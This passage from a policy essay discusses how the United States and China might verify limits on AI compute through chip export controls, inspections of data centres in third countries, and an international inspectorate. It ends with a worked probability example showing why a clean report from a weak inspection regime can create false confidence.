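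A different weakness of McGuire's approach is that Washington has not offered to relax the controls in return for inspections. Chinese companies could get off the Unverified List by passing an end-use check, but Beijing cannot earn similar relief by opening a data centre to inspectors, because Washington kept chip controls out of the AI talks. Bessent's Treasury could connect chip controls and the AI talks if Trump wanted it to. It has led the talks with China and, according to BIS, wrote the remote-use rule with the National Security Council.

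Relief may also become less attractive to China as it builds its own chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy under licence.

Data centres in other countries may be the best place to try an exchange. Under the November rule, an operator in Malaysia needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of American computing power. Washington could grant these licences more readily to operators that let inspectors check whether customers were staying within agreed limits. Inspectors would not have to enter China or the United States, or go near either country's military sites. China could fairly object to a system that examined only Chinese companies' work. The system might be easier to accept if it also covered American customers in the same building and if neither government employed the inspectors.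 Companies from both countries would still worry about their secrets, and Malaysia would also have to consent.

### In a body of many states

An international inspectorate for compute would start without the support of the United States, the country with the most influence over the supply of chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

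Even with American support, such a body would face the vetoes and divided votes that have held up action on Iran. Some members would also have far more to inspect than others. A country with three small data centres could open all of them at little risk and then vote to inspect everyone else, which gives the United States and China a reason to keep the body weak.

A compute regulator could still agree on common definitions of a data centre, an advanced chip and a reportable incident. Those definitions would also help the American and Chinese officials who have to decide when to use their new channel. The regulator could also train inspectors, collect voluntary declarations and visit sites that members offered.

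Some states would have a reason to volunteer for inspection. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might want to prove to Washington that its chips had not gone to China, and might find inspections by an international team easier to defend at home than inspections by American officials. The United States would have to accept the team's findings, and could reward these states with faster export licences. The inspectorate could then rely on the threat of an American penalty without needing a vote, but only in countries that needed American chips. It would also have to avoid becoming, or seeming to become, part of American export control, because otherwise China would have little reason to trust it.

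### Preparing before governments agree

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. In an article on the letter, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that verification technology would let both countries control their pace without naively trusting each other. The governments have not agreed to slow anything down, so the case for starting to build the tools now depends on how long they take to develop.

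Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve researchers, including Americans and Chinese, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation to explore how the two countries could turn goals for AI, such as "humans should stay in control", into concrete claims that an inspector could test, such as "this data centre holds no more than 10,000 chips".

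Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the first would include audits and interviews, the second technical proofs about a computation, and the third monitoring devices in chips or data centres. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing, and talks with public authorities and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. This might avoid a situation in which one side presents a finished device and the other spends years checking it for backdoors.

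In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI development need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. This preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. It also includes building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

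The case for starting with an incomplete inspection system is mostly practical. If an inspectorate already has staff and approved equipment when governments become willing to act, those governments only have to widen its powers. For compute, such a system could consist of domestic registers, shared definitions, a few voluntary visits and a clause letting members add challenge inspections later.

The IAEA's experience in Iraq supports this argument, up to a point. Before 1991 the agency mainly checked nuclear material that states had declared. Its discoveries in Iraq after the Gulf War led its Board to approve the Additional Protocol in 1997. Although the agency already had staff, laboratories and legal agreements to build on, the change took six years and applied only to states that accepted it. A similar delay would probably be too long for AI, so Baker's plan would work better if states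 agreed in advance to the wider powers and to a rule for when those powers would take effect.

Iraq is also the best example of the main objection to Baker's plan, that a weak system may create false confidence. During the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and correctly found nothing missing, but Iraq was working on a bomb in places they did not see. Anyone who took the clean reports as evidence about Iraq's whole nuclear programme was badly mistaken.

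A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a clean report from a weak system should change a government's mind. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster of chips, and the inspectors would find such a cluster a quarter of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the cluster exists falls only to

(0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) ≈ 0.24

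A minister who reads "no violations found" may treat the chance of a violation as close to zero and cut spending on satellites and spies, which would leave the country less safe than it would have been with no inspections.

The inspectorate could reduce this danger by stating in every report what share of the known chips it had checked and how likely its checks were to find hidden ones. It would have to be vague about which places it could not inspect, since anyone hiding chips would read the report too. Politicians may also ignore such warnings, particularly if they negotiated the agreement and want to call it a success. The risk seems acceptable for domestic registers and visits by invitation, because few people would mistake these for proof that a rival had no secret data centres. The risk would be much more serious if two governments limited their own AI development in reliance on an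 inspection system that covered only the sites each had chosen to declare.
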